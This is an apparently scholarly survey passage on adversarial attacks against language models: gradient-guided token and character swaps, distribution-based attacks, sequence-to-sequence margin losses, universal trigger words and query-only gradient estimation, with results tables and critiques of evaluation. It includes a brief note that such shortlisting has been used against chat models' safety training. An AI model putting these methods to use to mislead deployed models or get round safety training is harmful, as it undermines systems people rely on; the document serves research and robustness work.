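Training on real altered text protected the classifier better than training on perturbed vectors, but the attack still succeeded 69% of the time. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the quick attack used in training and the stronger beam search used in the test.

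Words proved much harder to attack than characters. To preserve the correct label, Ebrahimi and colleagues required the new word to have the same part of speech as the old one and a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. They also excluded other forms of the same word and stop words such as "the". Against a convolutional sentiment classifier, one or two swaps under these rules produced only 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. One of them replaced "good" with "terrific" in an otherwise strongly negative sentence.

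A character model computes a vector for any string, including misspellings, so a single typo can move a word's vector close to those of unrelated words. In this classifier, the nearest neighbours of the vector for "loral", a misspelling of "local", included "moral" and "coral". An attacker targeting a word model with a fixed vocabulary has far fewer vectors to choose from, and the rules about meaning exclude most of them.

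*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies HotFlip's estimate to a language model's reasoning text to find the swaps that would most hinder another model from learning by imitation.

### Shortlists and true losses

Attackers usually correct for the estimate's errors by using it only to draw up a shortlist. They then run the model on every candidate in the shortlist and keep the one with the highest true loss. Of the nine possible swaps in the small model, replacing "fine" with "dull" ranks fourth by the estimate but second by true rise in loss, so a shortlist of four, followed by four forward passes, would correct the mistake.

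In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used such a shortlist to attack four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. They took 300 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and chose the positions to attack at random. At each position, they measured the loss for each of the 50 highest-scoring tokens and swapped in the one that raised the loss most, if any did. As a control, they put random tokens at the positions that the attack had changed. The attack produced a higher loss than the control on all six models, whether it could change 5% or 30% of the tokens.

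They also varied the length of the shortlist on the smallest GPT-2, with up to 30% of the tokens changed:

| Replacement tokens | Average loss |
|---|---|
| None (clean text) | 3.92 |
| Random | 8.52 |
| Best of 1 candidate | 8.91 |
| Best of 50 candidates | 11.03 |
| Best of 100 candidates | 11.65 |

The token that the gradient ranked first was barely better than a random one. Nearly all of the attack's advantage came from measuring more candidates. With a shortlist of one, the attack also left a token unchanged whenever the swap would have lowered the loss, which could account for some of the difference from longer shortlists. We can't tell from the experiment how good the shortlist itself was, because Chan and colleagues didn't try the best of 50 random tokens. They also don't report how well the estimated ranking of the vocabulary agrees with the true one, which would be the most direct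 test.

Their choice of loss may make the gradient look worse than it is. They appear to have measured how well the model predicts the altered text, with the new tokens included as labels. An improbable new token then also raises the loss at its own position, and the gradient at its embedding doesn't include that increase. The attack has a small advantage on a measure that doesn't depend on labels. Chan and colleagues compared the text that the model generated after clean and altered passages, scoring the difference from 0 to 1. At 30%, the smallest GPT-2 scored 0.64 after the attack and 0.57 after random swaps.

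First-order estimates can be quite accurate in current language models when the change is gradual. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) reports a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's solutions to eight school mathematics problems. The test shrank one token's internal vector at one layer and measured the drop in the log-probability of the answer. Among the vectors that mattered most, the median drop was within about 10% of the estimate, though individual estimates may have been much worse. Shrinking a vector also keeps its direction, whereas swapping a token replaces the vector with a different one.

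Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) likewise attribute the gradient's errors on tokens to the distance between embeddings. Their method, *GlitchMiner*, searches for glitch tokens, which a language model can't repeat correctly when asked. It starts from one token and uses the gradient to estimate how uncertain the model would be about each of that token's 32 nearest neighbours. It then measures the true uncertainty for the eight with the highest estimates and moves to the one with the highest measured value. Across ten language models, it found an average of 612 glitch tokens in its first 1,000 guesses, 10.5% more than the best earlier method. But the earlier methods looked for unusual patterns among the embeddings, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of staying close to the starting token.

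A replacement token near the original makes the gradient estimate more reliable, but it usually changes the loss less, which is a drawback for an attacker. A long shortlist drawn from the whole vocabulary can find larger effects but requires more forward passes. Wu and colleagues note that attackers have used the same approach, shortlisting tokens by gradient and then measuring their actual effects, against the safety training of chat models.

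### Choosing several swaps together

Most attacks need more than one swap, and the number of combinations grows quickly. If each of 100 words has 15 possible replacements, there are about 57 trillion ways to replace five of them. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proves that finding the best combination is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. The first-order estimate makes the problem easy because it adds up the scores of the separate swaps. The attacker can take the best replacement for each word and keep the swaps with the highest scores. This ignores any effect that one swap has on another.

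Greedy search takes account of some of these effects. It makes the swap that helps most, then repeats the search on the altered text. If the attack's objective is submodular, meaning that changing a given word never helps more after other changes than before them, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest gain possible with the same number of swaps. This guarantee covers the gain in the target label's score, which may not be enough to change the prediction.

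Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two simplified classifiers. The first is a convolutional network with no softmax layer, non-overlapping word windows and nonnegative output weights. For this network, the attacker may use only replacements that don't lower any filter's response. The second is a recurrent network whose state is a single number and whose output is proportional to the last state. Its weights on the previous state and on the output must be positive, and its activation function must be increasing and concave.

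The small model's last logit for B meets the recurrent network's conditions if the sign of the state is reversed. Each swap then adds a fixed amount to the logit regardless of the other words, so greedy search finds the best combination. Even in this simple model, the guarantee for the logit doesn't carry over to the sequence loss, where returns grow instead of diminishing. Replacing "fine" with "dull" raises the loss by 0.460 in the original text, but by 0.656 if "dull" has already replaced "good", because the cross-entropy gets steeper as A loses probability.

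Plain greedy search is also slow, since it tests every replacement for every word before making a single swap. Lei and colleagues used the gradient to narrow the search. Each round of their method has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient at each word's embedding.
2. Select the five words with the longest gradients.
3. Try combinations of replacements for these words and measure the target label's true probability for each.
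4. Keep the best combination.

The rounds continue until that probability exceeds 0.7 or the attack has used up its allowance of words. As printed, the algorithm tries all combinations, which could mean about a million texts per round with 15 replacements per word. Its reported running times are shorter than those of plain greedy search, so it must have tried far fewer.

Gradient length is a cruder guide than swap score because it doesn't depend on which replacements are available. In the small model, the longest gradient is at "the", but the best swap is at "good". Such a mistake matters less when five words are selected at once.

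Lei and colleagues compared three searches on a convolutional classifier, each allowed to replace up to 20% of a text's words with words of similar meaning. On Yelp reviews, their guided search succeeded on 55.9% of the texts, plain greedy search on 45.0%, and replacements chosen from the first-order estimate alone on 9.1%. On e-mails classified as spam or non-spam, the success rates were 45.3%, 24.9% and 3.4%, respectively. The guided search took 13% to 37% as long as plain greedy search, depending on the dataset and word limit.

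The gradient-guided search beats one that tests every swap individually, partly because the classifier kept 5% dropout switched on, so it randomly ignored some of its units on every run. Lei and colleagues point out that this noise could hide the effect of a single swap, whereas the effect of five swaps was easier to detect. The advantage over plain greedy search might therefore be smaller on a classifier without such noise, though testing several swaps together also helps to find combinations that work only jointly.

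### One word for every text

The searches described so far start over for each text. In 2019, Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, looked instead for words that fool a classifier when inserted into any text. They began with random words. For each text in a training set, they inserted the current words, moved each inserted word's embedding along the gradient of the loss, and replaced it with the nearest real word by cosine distance. They carried the new words over to the next text, so the words adapted to the whole set.

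Adding the word "abandonware" to the start of every AG News story cut an LSTM's accuracy from 93.42% to 49.72%. Adding three words cut it to 25.35%, close to the 25% a classifier gets by assigning every story to the same class. Two other recurrent classifiers still scored 87.92% and 89.07% with one added word, but fell to 25.23% and 28.53% with three.

A single-word attack at the end of a text left the LSTM with 88.72% accuracy, far more than one at the start, even though vanishing gradients and the noise tests on Mamba both suggest attacking the end. An attacker should probably measure the effect of position instead of assuming it.

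### Optimising a distribution over tokens

A different approach is to postpone the choice of tokens until the end. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that does this, called gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA). It gives every position in the text a list of adjustable numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns each list into probabilities. These probabilities change smoothly, so an attacker can optimise them by ordinary gradient descent and then draw real tokens from the result.

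The model has to accept probabilities as input for this to work. GBDA feeds it a weighted average of the token embeddings:

e(π) = π₁e₁ + π₂e₂ + …

where πⱼ is the probability of token j. If one token has probability 1, this is just that token's embedding. For any other mixture, the loss can be misleading. In the small model, an even mixture of "good" and "dull" as the first word gives a cross-entropy of 0.668 at the first output. The real words give 0.153 and 1.868, with an average of 1.010.

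GBDA reduces this problem with the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation of random sampling. It adds random noise to the adjustable numbers, divides the results by a temperature T and applies the softmax. At a low temperature, almost all the probability falls on one token, and which token varies with the noise. The model therefore receives input close to real text during the optimisation, while the gradient can still pass back to the adjustable numbers.

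The objective has three terms. The first is a margin loss, which falls to zero once a wrong label's logit exceeds the correct one's by a chosen amount, leaving the optimisation to reduce the other two terms. The second is a language model's loss on the altered text, which is lower for more fluent text. The language model must share the attacked model's vocabulary because both take the same lists of probabilities as input, so Guo and colleagues trained one for their attacks on BERT, a transformer that many text classifiers build on. The third term uses BERTScore, which matches each token of the original with the most similar token of the altered text. It compares vectors that depend on context, whereas a fixed embedding gives a word the same vector in every sentence.

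The optimisation runs for 100 steps. It starts from a distribution that strongly favours the original text: with a vocabulary of 30,000, each original token begins with a probability of 84% or 99%, depending on the setting. The attacker then draws up to 100 texts and stops at the first one that the classifier gets wrong. Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts per task:

| Task | BERT, clean | BERT, attacked | GPT-2, clean | GPT-2, attacked |
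|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia (topics) | 99.2% | 7.1% | 99.2% | 5.2% |
| AG News (topics) | 95.1% | 3.5% | 94.8% | 6.6% |
| Yelp (sentiment) | 97.3% | 4.4% | 97.8% | 2.9% |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 93.0% | 1.8% | 93.8% | 7.6% |

BERT-Attack, a strong search method that doesn't use gradients, reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News to 10.6%. GBDA took about 20 seconds per text, roughly as long as BERT-Attack.

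Tokens drawn from the distribution can still change when they are converted to text and tokenized again. For example, an attack may select the pieces "jui" and "cy", which join to form "juicy", but the model's tokenizer may split that word into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens. The accuracies in the table account for these changes because Guo and colleagues converted each attack to text and retokenized it before the final test.

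GBDA can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them, because each position has exactly one distribution. It also has to adjust a number for every vocabulary token at every position. For a text of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, that is three million numbers, even though most attacks change only a few tokens.

Crowd workers shown a clean text and an altered one for up to ten seconds identified the altered text 76.06% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate was 78.04% for BAE, a competing attack that does not use gradients.

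The similarity term doesn't guarantee that the correct label stays the same. In one published example, the model classifies whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The first sentence says that pesticide levels shouldn't exceed official limits where these exist. The second originally said that no limit had been assigned, and the model correctly classified the pair as a contradiction. GBDA changed "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value", and the prediction switched to implication. Guo and colleagues count this as a successful attack, but a careful reader might well consider the new prediction correct.

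## Attacks on translation and summarisation models

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label changes. A translation can change from "the dog sleeps" to "a dog sleeps" without getting worse, so an attacker first has to decide which changes count as success. Researchers have set at least three goals: reducing the translation's quality in any way, changing the word at every position, and making a chosen word appear. Raising the sequence loss on a reference translation is enough for the first goal. It works poorly for the second, because a few very improbable tokens can raise the average loss while the rest of the output stays the same. For the third, the loss requires the attacker to specify a position for the chosen word, although the word could appear anywhere.

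In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) designed losses for the second and third goals. They attacked translation models and summarisation models, which shorten a long news sentence into something like a headline. They left out the first goal as too easy, since changing a single "the" in the output would meet it.

### Margin losses for sequences

Let sₜ be the token that the model originally wrote at position t, and let zₜ(y) be the logit of token y there. To change every position, the attacker minimises

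L = Σₜ max(−κ, zₜ(sₜ) − max zₜ(y)), with the inner maximum over all tokens y other than sₜ

Each term measures the original token's lead over its strongest rival. Once the rival is ahead by a margin κ, the term stays at −κ and its gradient is zero. (Cheng and colleagues write ε for the margin, which has nothing to do with a perturbation budget.)

In the small model, the lead of A over B is twice the state. For "good the fine" the leads are 1.8, 0.9 and 2.05. If the attacker has already replaced "good" with "dull", the states are −0.85, −0.425 and 0.5875, and the output is B B A. Only the third position still has to change. With κ = 0, the margin loss gets its whole gradient from that position. Under cross-entropy, that position contributes only 13% of the sum of the values 1 − p, and the rest comes from the two positions where the token has already changed.

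*On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses a smooth alternative. The attack maximises the sum of log(1 − pₜ), where pₜ is the probability of the reference token. The derivative with respect to that token's logit has magnitude pₜ instead of 1 − pₜ, so tokens that the model still gets right contribute most to the gradient. In the example, the third position accounts for 63% of the total.

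Cheng and colleagues call the second goal the non-overlapping attack and say it leaves no word in common with the original output. Their loss and success test require less, because they compare the two outputs position by position. In one published success, the summary "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" became "a vision for the world". The two differ at every position but share "a", "the" and "world". An output that only gained a word at the front would usually pass too.

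For a keyword k, the loss is

L = minₜ max(−κ, max zₜ(y) − zₜ(k)), with the inner maximum over all tokens y other than k

The minimum selects the position where the keyword is closest to having the highest score. If the keyword is B in the small model, that's the second position, and replacing "the" with "dull" produces A B A. Cheng and colleagues motivate this attack with a sentence about a policeman who helps protesters. Changing only the German verb "hilft" (helps) to "verhaftet" (arrests) would turn it into a report of an arrest.

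With several keywords, the attacker adds up their losses. Two keywords may then compete for one position, so a mask sets the loss there to infinity as soon as one of them is the model's top choice, and the others have to go elsewhere. (As printed, the formula also bars the keyword that already holds the position. Presumably the program stops counting a keyword once it has a place.)

### Projecting onto real words

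Cheng and colleagues first tried the approach of Gong, Wang and colleagues, who optimised the vectors freely and rounded them to the nearest words at the end. In a keyword attack on 100 news sentences, it failed every time. Seq2Sick therefore rounds during the search. If δᵢ is the change to the embedding xᵢ of word i, the attack minimises

L(X + δ) + λ₁ Σᵢ‖δᵢ‖ + λ₂ Σᵢ(distance from xᵢ + δᵢ to the nearest word)

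under the condition that every xᵢ + δᵢ is the embedding of a real word. The method is projected gradient descent with an unusual projection. Instead of bringing the total change back within a budget, it replaces each vector by the nearest word embedding after every step, and computes the next gradient on real text. A step still has to pass the midpoint to another word, or the projection undoes it.

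The second term, called group lasso, limits how many words change. In each round, the algorithm shortens every δᵢ by a fixed amount, or sets it to zero if it was shorter than that. If the amount is 0.1, changes of length 0.05 and 0.5 become 0 and 0.4. A penalty on the squared lengths would shrink both by the same percentage, so nearly every word would stay slightly displaced. Cheng and colleagues found that with this penalty, most of the input words turned into other words.

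They call the third term gradient regularisation. It draws the vectors towards regions that contain words, because the search otherwise tends to drift into empty parts of the embedding space, where even the nearest word is far away. The term is zero for any text that meets the condition, so it can affect the search only between projections.

### What Seq2Sick achieved

The targets were LSTM encoder-decoders that read and wrote whole words. The summarisation model had trained on 380,000 pairs of news texts and headlines, and the English-German translation model on 453,000 sentence pairs. The test sentences averaged 30 to 36 words in the three summarisation datasets (Gigaword, DUC2003 and DUC2004) and 11.5 words in the translation dataset. Each cell gives the success rate, with the average number of changed input words in brackets:

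| Goal | Gigaword | DUC2003 | DUC2004 | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every position different | 86.0% (2.17) | 85.2% (2.90) | 84.2% (2.50) | 89.4% (3.5) |
| One keyword | 99.8% (2.04) | 99.6% (2.25) | 99.6% (2.21) | 100.0% (1.8) |
| Two keywords | 96.5% (4.96) | 87.6% (5.57) | 87.8% (5.1) | 91.0% (4.0) |
| Three keywords | 43.0% (8.86) | 38.3% (9.35) | 37.4% (9.3) | 69.6% (5.3) |

The paper's abstract reports high success rates with fewer than three changed words. This is true of attacks that target a single keyword and, in summarisation only, of the non-overlapping attack, which changes the word at every position in the output. In translation, the non-overlapping attack required changing an average of 3.5 of the 11.5 words in the input sentence, or 30%, and targeting three keywords required changing 46%.

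The single-keyword attack had a 17% lower success rate against a transformer that reads pieces of words, and it needed larger changes to the input. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the transformer's attention. Using pieces instead of whole words may also have contributed. They conclude that sequence models are harder to fool than image classifiers because their inputs are discrete and their possible outputs are almost endless.

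### Misspelling the source

In 2017 Facebook's translator rendered an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest. The error apparently came from reading one word as another that differs by a single character. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) opened *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* with this case, then deliberately searched for such errors in models that read the source text character by character. They ranked edits by HotFlip's first-order score and added a new edit, the swap of two neighbouring letters. As in HotFlip, an edit could not produce a word in the vocabulary. This rules out changing the German "Nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked), because "naked" would then be the correct translation.

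Three attacks use the sequence loss with different labels or weights. The untargeted attack raises the loss on the whole reference. The controlled attack removes one word from the translation by raising the cross-entropy of that word alone, with a weight of zero everywhere else. The targeted attack replaces that word with a chosen one by lowering the cross-entropy of the new word.

They also checked the gradient estimate by flipping the best-ranked character in every word of the German test sentences and comparing the estimated rise in loss with the actual rise. The rank correlation was 0.61, which is good enough for ranking edits. Part of the correlation may come from sentence length, though, because both quantities are sums over words and tend to be larger for long sentences.

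In the untargeted test, the attack made one edit to every word. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured the damage in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short runs of words a translation shares with a reference. The French-English model scored 37.5 on clean text with a slightly better decoding method. Edits chosen by the gradient lowered the score to between 4.3 and 5.0, and random edits lowered it to between 4.9 and 7.0. For letter swaps in German and Czech, random swaps did slightly more damage. When every word is edited anyway, the gradient can only decide which letter to change, and a translation with a BLEU of 5 can hardly get worse. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that untargeted attacks are a poor way to compare attackers on such a fragile system.

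The gradient helped much more in the controlled attack. To remove a given word from the translation, the gradient attack needed an average of 1.9 character changes in French, 1.9 in German and 1.5 in Czech, while random edits needed 7.7, 6.5 and 5.3. The gradient attack sent a fifth to a quarter as many queries to the model as the random one, but running backward passes and sorting the gradients made the running times about equal.

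A good controlled attack should leave the rest of the translation unchanged. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this by blanking out the unwanted word in the original translation and computing the BLEU score of this ideal result against the original. An attack succeeds if the translation it produces scores at least a chosen fraction of that. As stated, this criterion would also pass an attack that changed nothing, so they must have checked separately that the word was gone. The gradient attack did far better than random edits by this measure too.

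Targeted attacks were much harder. Attempts to replace a word in the translation with the model's second choice for that position worked some of the time, but attempts to replace it with the hundredth choice worked less than a tenth as often. In one successful attack, changing "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut" changed the translation from "therapist" to "psychopath". The model wasn't strong to begin with. It had translated the unaltered sentence, about a violin maker and psychotherapist, as "he's a wizard maker and a therapist's therapist".

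Training on altered text helped a great deal and took about three times as long as ordinary training. The BLEU scores for French were:

| Training data | Clean text | Natural misspellings | Random edits | Gradient-chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 37.54 | 19.17 | 6.85 | 5.36 |
| With random edits | 34.48 | 21.59 | 32.62 | 13.60 |
| With gradient-chosen edits | 37.15 | 23.65 | 32.72 | 31.94 |
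| With gradient-chosen edits, natural misspellings and random noise | 37.81 | 30.27 | 32.00 | 30.01 |

Training on random edits gave little protection against chosen edits, while training on chosen edits protected about equally well against both kinds. However, the attack in the last column is the same quick attack that produced the training data. As with the classifiers trained on HotFlip's edits, a slower beam search might still find more errors.

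### When the input means something else

If an attack changes "he's very friendly" to "he's very adversarial", a good translation model will produce a very different sentence. That sentence will score lower against the old reference, even though it correctly translates the new input. Michel and colleagues raised this objection against most earlier attacks on sequence models. They argue that an adversarial example should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the output, and that a paper should report both effects.

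Their criterion needs two numbers. The first is the similarity between the original and the altered source, from 0 to 1. The second is the relative fall in the translation's similarity to the reference. If that similarity falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the relative fall is 0.25, and if it rises, the fall counts as zero. The attack succeeds if

source similarity + relative fall > 1

If an edit leaves the source with a similarity of 0.8, a faithful translator could be expected to lose about 0.2 of its score, and only a larger loss counts against it. That reasoning assumes the two scores are comparable. The sum also has a loophole, since an attack that reduces the output's score to zero passes if the edited source is even slightly similar to the original. Michel and colleagues recommend the sum only when a single number is needed.

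People rated pairs of sentences from 0 (completely different, or one of them meaningless) to 5 (the same meaning, both well formed), and their ratings were compared with three automatic scores. The pairs came from attacks on a French-English model, with one to three words changed. BLEU had a correlation of 0.415 with the ratings for French sources and 0.357 for English translations. The best score was chrF, which counts shared runs of characters instead of words, but it agreed only moderately with the ratings, with correlations of 0.586 and 0.497.

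The attack itself swaps words by HotFlip's score with one change that brings it closer to FGSM. Michel and colleagues found that it worked better when they replaced the gradient with its sign. They compared three rules for the new word: any word in the vocabulary, one of the ten nearest neighbours of the old word, or a misspelling of the old word that isn't in the vocabulary. With three swaps per sentence, the results for French-English models that read whole words were as follows, on a scale where the threshold is 100:

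| Model | Permitted replacement | Source similarity | Relative fall | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Any word | 74.3 | 25.6 | 99.9 |
| LSTM | Near neighbour | 77.6 | 15.2 | 92.8 |
| LSTM | Misspelling | 86.6 | 23.6 | 110.2 |
| Transformer | Any word | 73.2 | 24.7 | 97.9 |
| Transformer | Near neighbour | 77.9 | 18.6 | 96.5 |
| Transformer | Misspelling | 87.0 | 21.8 | 108.8 |

Choosing replacement words freely fails here when judged by the sum, although it looks like the best attack when judged only by damage to the output. Across three languages and four models, it passed only once, with a sum of 100.5. Attacks limited to near neighbours never passed, while misspellings always did, including against models that read pieces of words.

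Using chrF favours misspellings, because swapping two letters leaves most runs of characters intact, while a perfect synonym may share none with the original word. Michel and colleagues acknowledge this. When measured with METEOR, a score that recognises synonyms, near neighbours preserved Czech and German sources better than misspellings did. A model with a fixed word list also has no entry for a misspelt word, so this attack partly measures the length of the list.

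One of their own examples shows that the output score can also be wrong. Two misspellings changed the translation of a sentence from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969". The translation lost the month, but the relative fall in the score was zero, presumably because the reference happens to contain "is".

Their training experiment supports the objection without relying on the sum. They trained the LSTM on altered sources paired with the original reference translations. The reference is still correct when the source is misspelt, but it's often wrong after a free word swap. Training only on misspelt sources left the French-English model's chrF on clean text almost unchanged (55.60, against 55.67 before), while training only on free swaps lowered it to 53.39. The misspelling attack then caused a relative fall of 15.7 in the model trained on misspellings and 25.7 in the one trained on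 free swaps, compared with 23.6 in the model trained on neither.

### Earlier attacks by the same standard

The published Seq2Sick results include the BLEU similarity between original and altered inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, but not the fall in score against reference translations, so the sum can't be calculated. The similarity was 0.77 to 0.83 for the non-overlapping attack on summaries, but 0.35 for the same attack on translations and 0.21 for three keywords.

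The printed examples are weaker than these figures suggest. To get the German words "Hund sitzt" (dog sits) into a translation about two men in swimming trunks, the attack changed the source to "Two men wearing dog Leon comes in the air". "Hund" is the correct translation of the inserted word "dog". To get "police arrest" into a summary about food shortages in North Korea, the attack inserted "detectives" and "apprehended". Cheng and colleagues noticed that the inserted words and the keywords tend to occur together in the training data, and took this as a sign that the model fails to focus on the right parts of the input. A simpler explanation is that the summariser paraphrased its input. Michel and colleagues suggest that keyword attacks should also be checked for the keyword's translation in the altered source, and these two examples would do badly on such a check.

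Cheng and colleagues conclude that their attack preserves meaning because the sentiment predicted by an online classifier changed for only 2.2% of 500 altered news sentences. But "Asia's leaders" and "Lynn's leaders" have the same sentiment and different meanings. They also argue from perplexity that the sentences kept their structure. On DUC2003, perplexity rose modestly from 102 to 114 for the non-overlapping attack, but to 352 for the two-keyword attack.

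The character attacks are better at keeping the text readable. A reader can easily recover "Psychotherapeut" from its misspelling, and the controlled attack usually changed only one or two characters. But the hardest targeted attacks produced words that nobody could be expected to translate, such as "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt" for "Wettbewerb" (competition).

Later attacks were designed to preserve the source sentence's meaning. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, which can use a score such as BLEU as its reward without needing the score's gradient. They report stable, meaning-preserving attacks on recurrent and transformer translators. Sadrizadeh and colleagues returned to gradients and projection in TransFool, but used a language model's embeddings to measure similarity.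 Their altered sentences stayed highly similar to the originals but severely damaged the translations, and they also worked on translators that the attack had not used.

### Translators since 2024

Misspellings were the only attack that consistently passed the test of Michel and colleagues. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) found that recent multilingual models and large language models handle spelling errors, abbreviations and other noise far better than older translation models, even when both perform about equally on clean text. None of the open models was trained specifically for robustness. However, this kind of noise isn't chosen to do the most damage, so a gradient attack might still find a harmful misspelling.

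Most attacks from 2025 and 2026 instead aim to produce harder test sentences, because standard test sets have become too easy to separate good translation models from better ones. Researchers let the attack change the source's meaning, then judge the new translation against the new source rather than the outdated reference, using either human raters or a model trained to predict their ratings. The new source must be a sentence that somebody could reasonably want translated.

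In *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite a sentence ten times. They showed it the translation after each attempt and kept the version whose translation was rated worst. On 100 news, social media and other texts from a standard test set, average translation quality fell from 85.6 to 67.0 out of 100 for Google Translate. For Gemma 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from between 89 and 90 to about 77.

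Using the same noisy rating both to pick the worst of several versions and to report the result exaggerates the fall in quality, but expert human raters confirmed the overall findings. Rewriting lowered the texts' naturalness from 93 to 83 out of 100, as scored by a language model. When the rewriter could write a text from scratch instead of changing a given one, quality fell to between 45 and 59 and naturalness to 30.

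The closest descendant of the gradient attacks is *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026). It uses a model that predicts translation quality from the source text alone, and chooses token swaps by HotFlip's score to lower the predicted quality, without taking a gradient from a translator. A second phase swaps more tokens to make the text fluent again. In one example, "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today".

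The method lowered the average score from 0.93 to 0.82 on an automatic quality scale from 0 to 1, across three translators and five languages. The score fell by 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash and by 0.13 for NLLB, a much weaker open model, so the method isn't limited to weak translators. Asking a language model to replace two words lowered the average to 0.86.

The human ratings show a smaller effect. On a scale from 1 to 5, raters gave NLLB's translations 3.8 for the original texts and 3.4 for the altered ones, with overlapping confidence intervals. Their ratings of the English itself fell much further, from 4.0 to 2.4 for grammar and from 4.4 to 2.8 for plausibility, so some of the difficulty probably comes from bad English. For example, it's hard to say what the correct German would be for methods that "will not mince to people". NLLB's German means that they are not helpful, which is a sensible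 interpretation of what a human author would have meant.

Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, got better English by training the rewriter. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for lowering the predicted translation quality, and also for writing grammatically, keeping the length similar and meeting a minimum similarity to the original. Average quality on the texts used in training fell from 0.63 to 0.48, compared with 0.64 for the same model without this training. On unseen texts from the year before, it fell from 0.74 to 0.54.

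The reward and the evaluation used the same kind of automatic rating, so the human ratings matter more. Ten native German speakers' ratings of the translations fell from 56.5 to 41.3 out of 100, while their ratings of the English fell only from 69.8 to 67.1 for grammar and from 67.1 to 60.0 for naturalness. The training had used translations into Italian, not German. The rated translations came from NLLB, so the experiment doesn't show how the strongest current translation models would perform.

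The rewriter's texts became repetitive when it was trained for too long to optimise the attack's score. They were still varied after 2,000 training steps, but after 3,500 the phrase "high high" appeared 1,965 times.

Its similarity rule is also loose. "Another valiant attempt to flog poshness to the little people" became "another swell shot at slumming it with the common folk", which is good English but has a different meaning. Zogaj and colleagues tried a reward that kept rising with similarity, but the rewriter then made only minimal edits. These results show that fluent sentences can still defeat modern translation models, but they provide little evidence about whether a small, meaning-preserving edit to an ordinary sentence can do so, which is what Michel and colleagues wanted an attack to show.

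A translation model can also be too robust. *Sometimes We Want Translationese* (2021) describes models that translate a source with scrambled word order as if the order were normal, and treats this as a loss of faithfulness. Kalikman and colleagues found similar behaviour in NLLB. When they changed a phrase like "lifetime manufacturer warranty" to end in "joist", the Czech translation omitted that word. An evaluation based only on changes in the output would count this as a failed attack, even though the translation leaves out part of the source.

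Researchers have not agreed on how to add up these faults. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) argues that overlap scores such as BLEU and chrF are poorly suited to a task with many acceptable answers, and that both human and automatic ratings often use arbitrary scales. It collects user-submitted examples that current translation models fail on and sorts them by type of difficulty.

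## When an API returns probabilities but no gradient

Many companies keep their models' weights private and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which takes a text and returns an answer. Some APIs also return probabilities. An attacker with this score access can still measure a loss, but each measurement takes a query (one call to the model), which may cost money.

Without the weights, the attacker can't compute the gradient, which would rank every possible token swap after one backward pass. The attacker also has no access to the embedding table, so can't see which tokens have nearby embeddings. For translation, the attacker can't use teacher forcing unless the API offers it.

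The full logits are also hidden, but this matters less if the API returns every probability. Softmax divides all the exponentials by the same sum, so

ln pᵢ − ln pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ

Margin losses use only differences between logits, which equal differences between log probabilities, so an attacker can compute these losses exactly from the probabilities. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used a margin loss of this kind to attack image classifiers. They found that taking the logarithm was essential, because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability, and the differences among the rest are then tiny.

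### Rebuilding a gradient from queries

ZOO is short for zeroth order optimization, which means optimisation from the values of a function without its derivatives. To estimate one entry of the gradient, Chen and colleagues raised one number of the image by a small amount h, lowered it by the same amount, and measured the loss both times:

gᵢ ≈ (loss with xᵢ + h − loss with xᵢ − h) / 2h

An attacker who sees only probabilities can estimate the gradient with finite differences. For each number in the input, the attacker queries the model once with that number raised by a small amount h and once with it lowered by h, then divides the difference between the outputs by 2h. The ZOO paper (Chen et al., 2017) used h = 0.0001. The estimate is usually very accurate, but it takes two queries for every number in the input. Inception-v3, an image classifier, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours,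 or 268,203 numbers, so estimating a single gradient takes 536,406 queries, compared with one backward pass for someone who has the weights.

Chen and colleagues avoided most of this work by estimating only 128 gradient entries at a time and updating the image after each batch. They also searched for a perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged it to the size of the image, which left 3,072 numbers to adjust. Within 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries, the attack caused Inception-v3 to misclassify 88.9% of 150 images. The white-box attack it is based on succeeded on all of them, with changes about a third as large.

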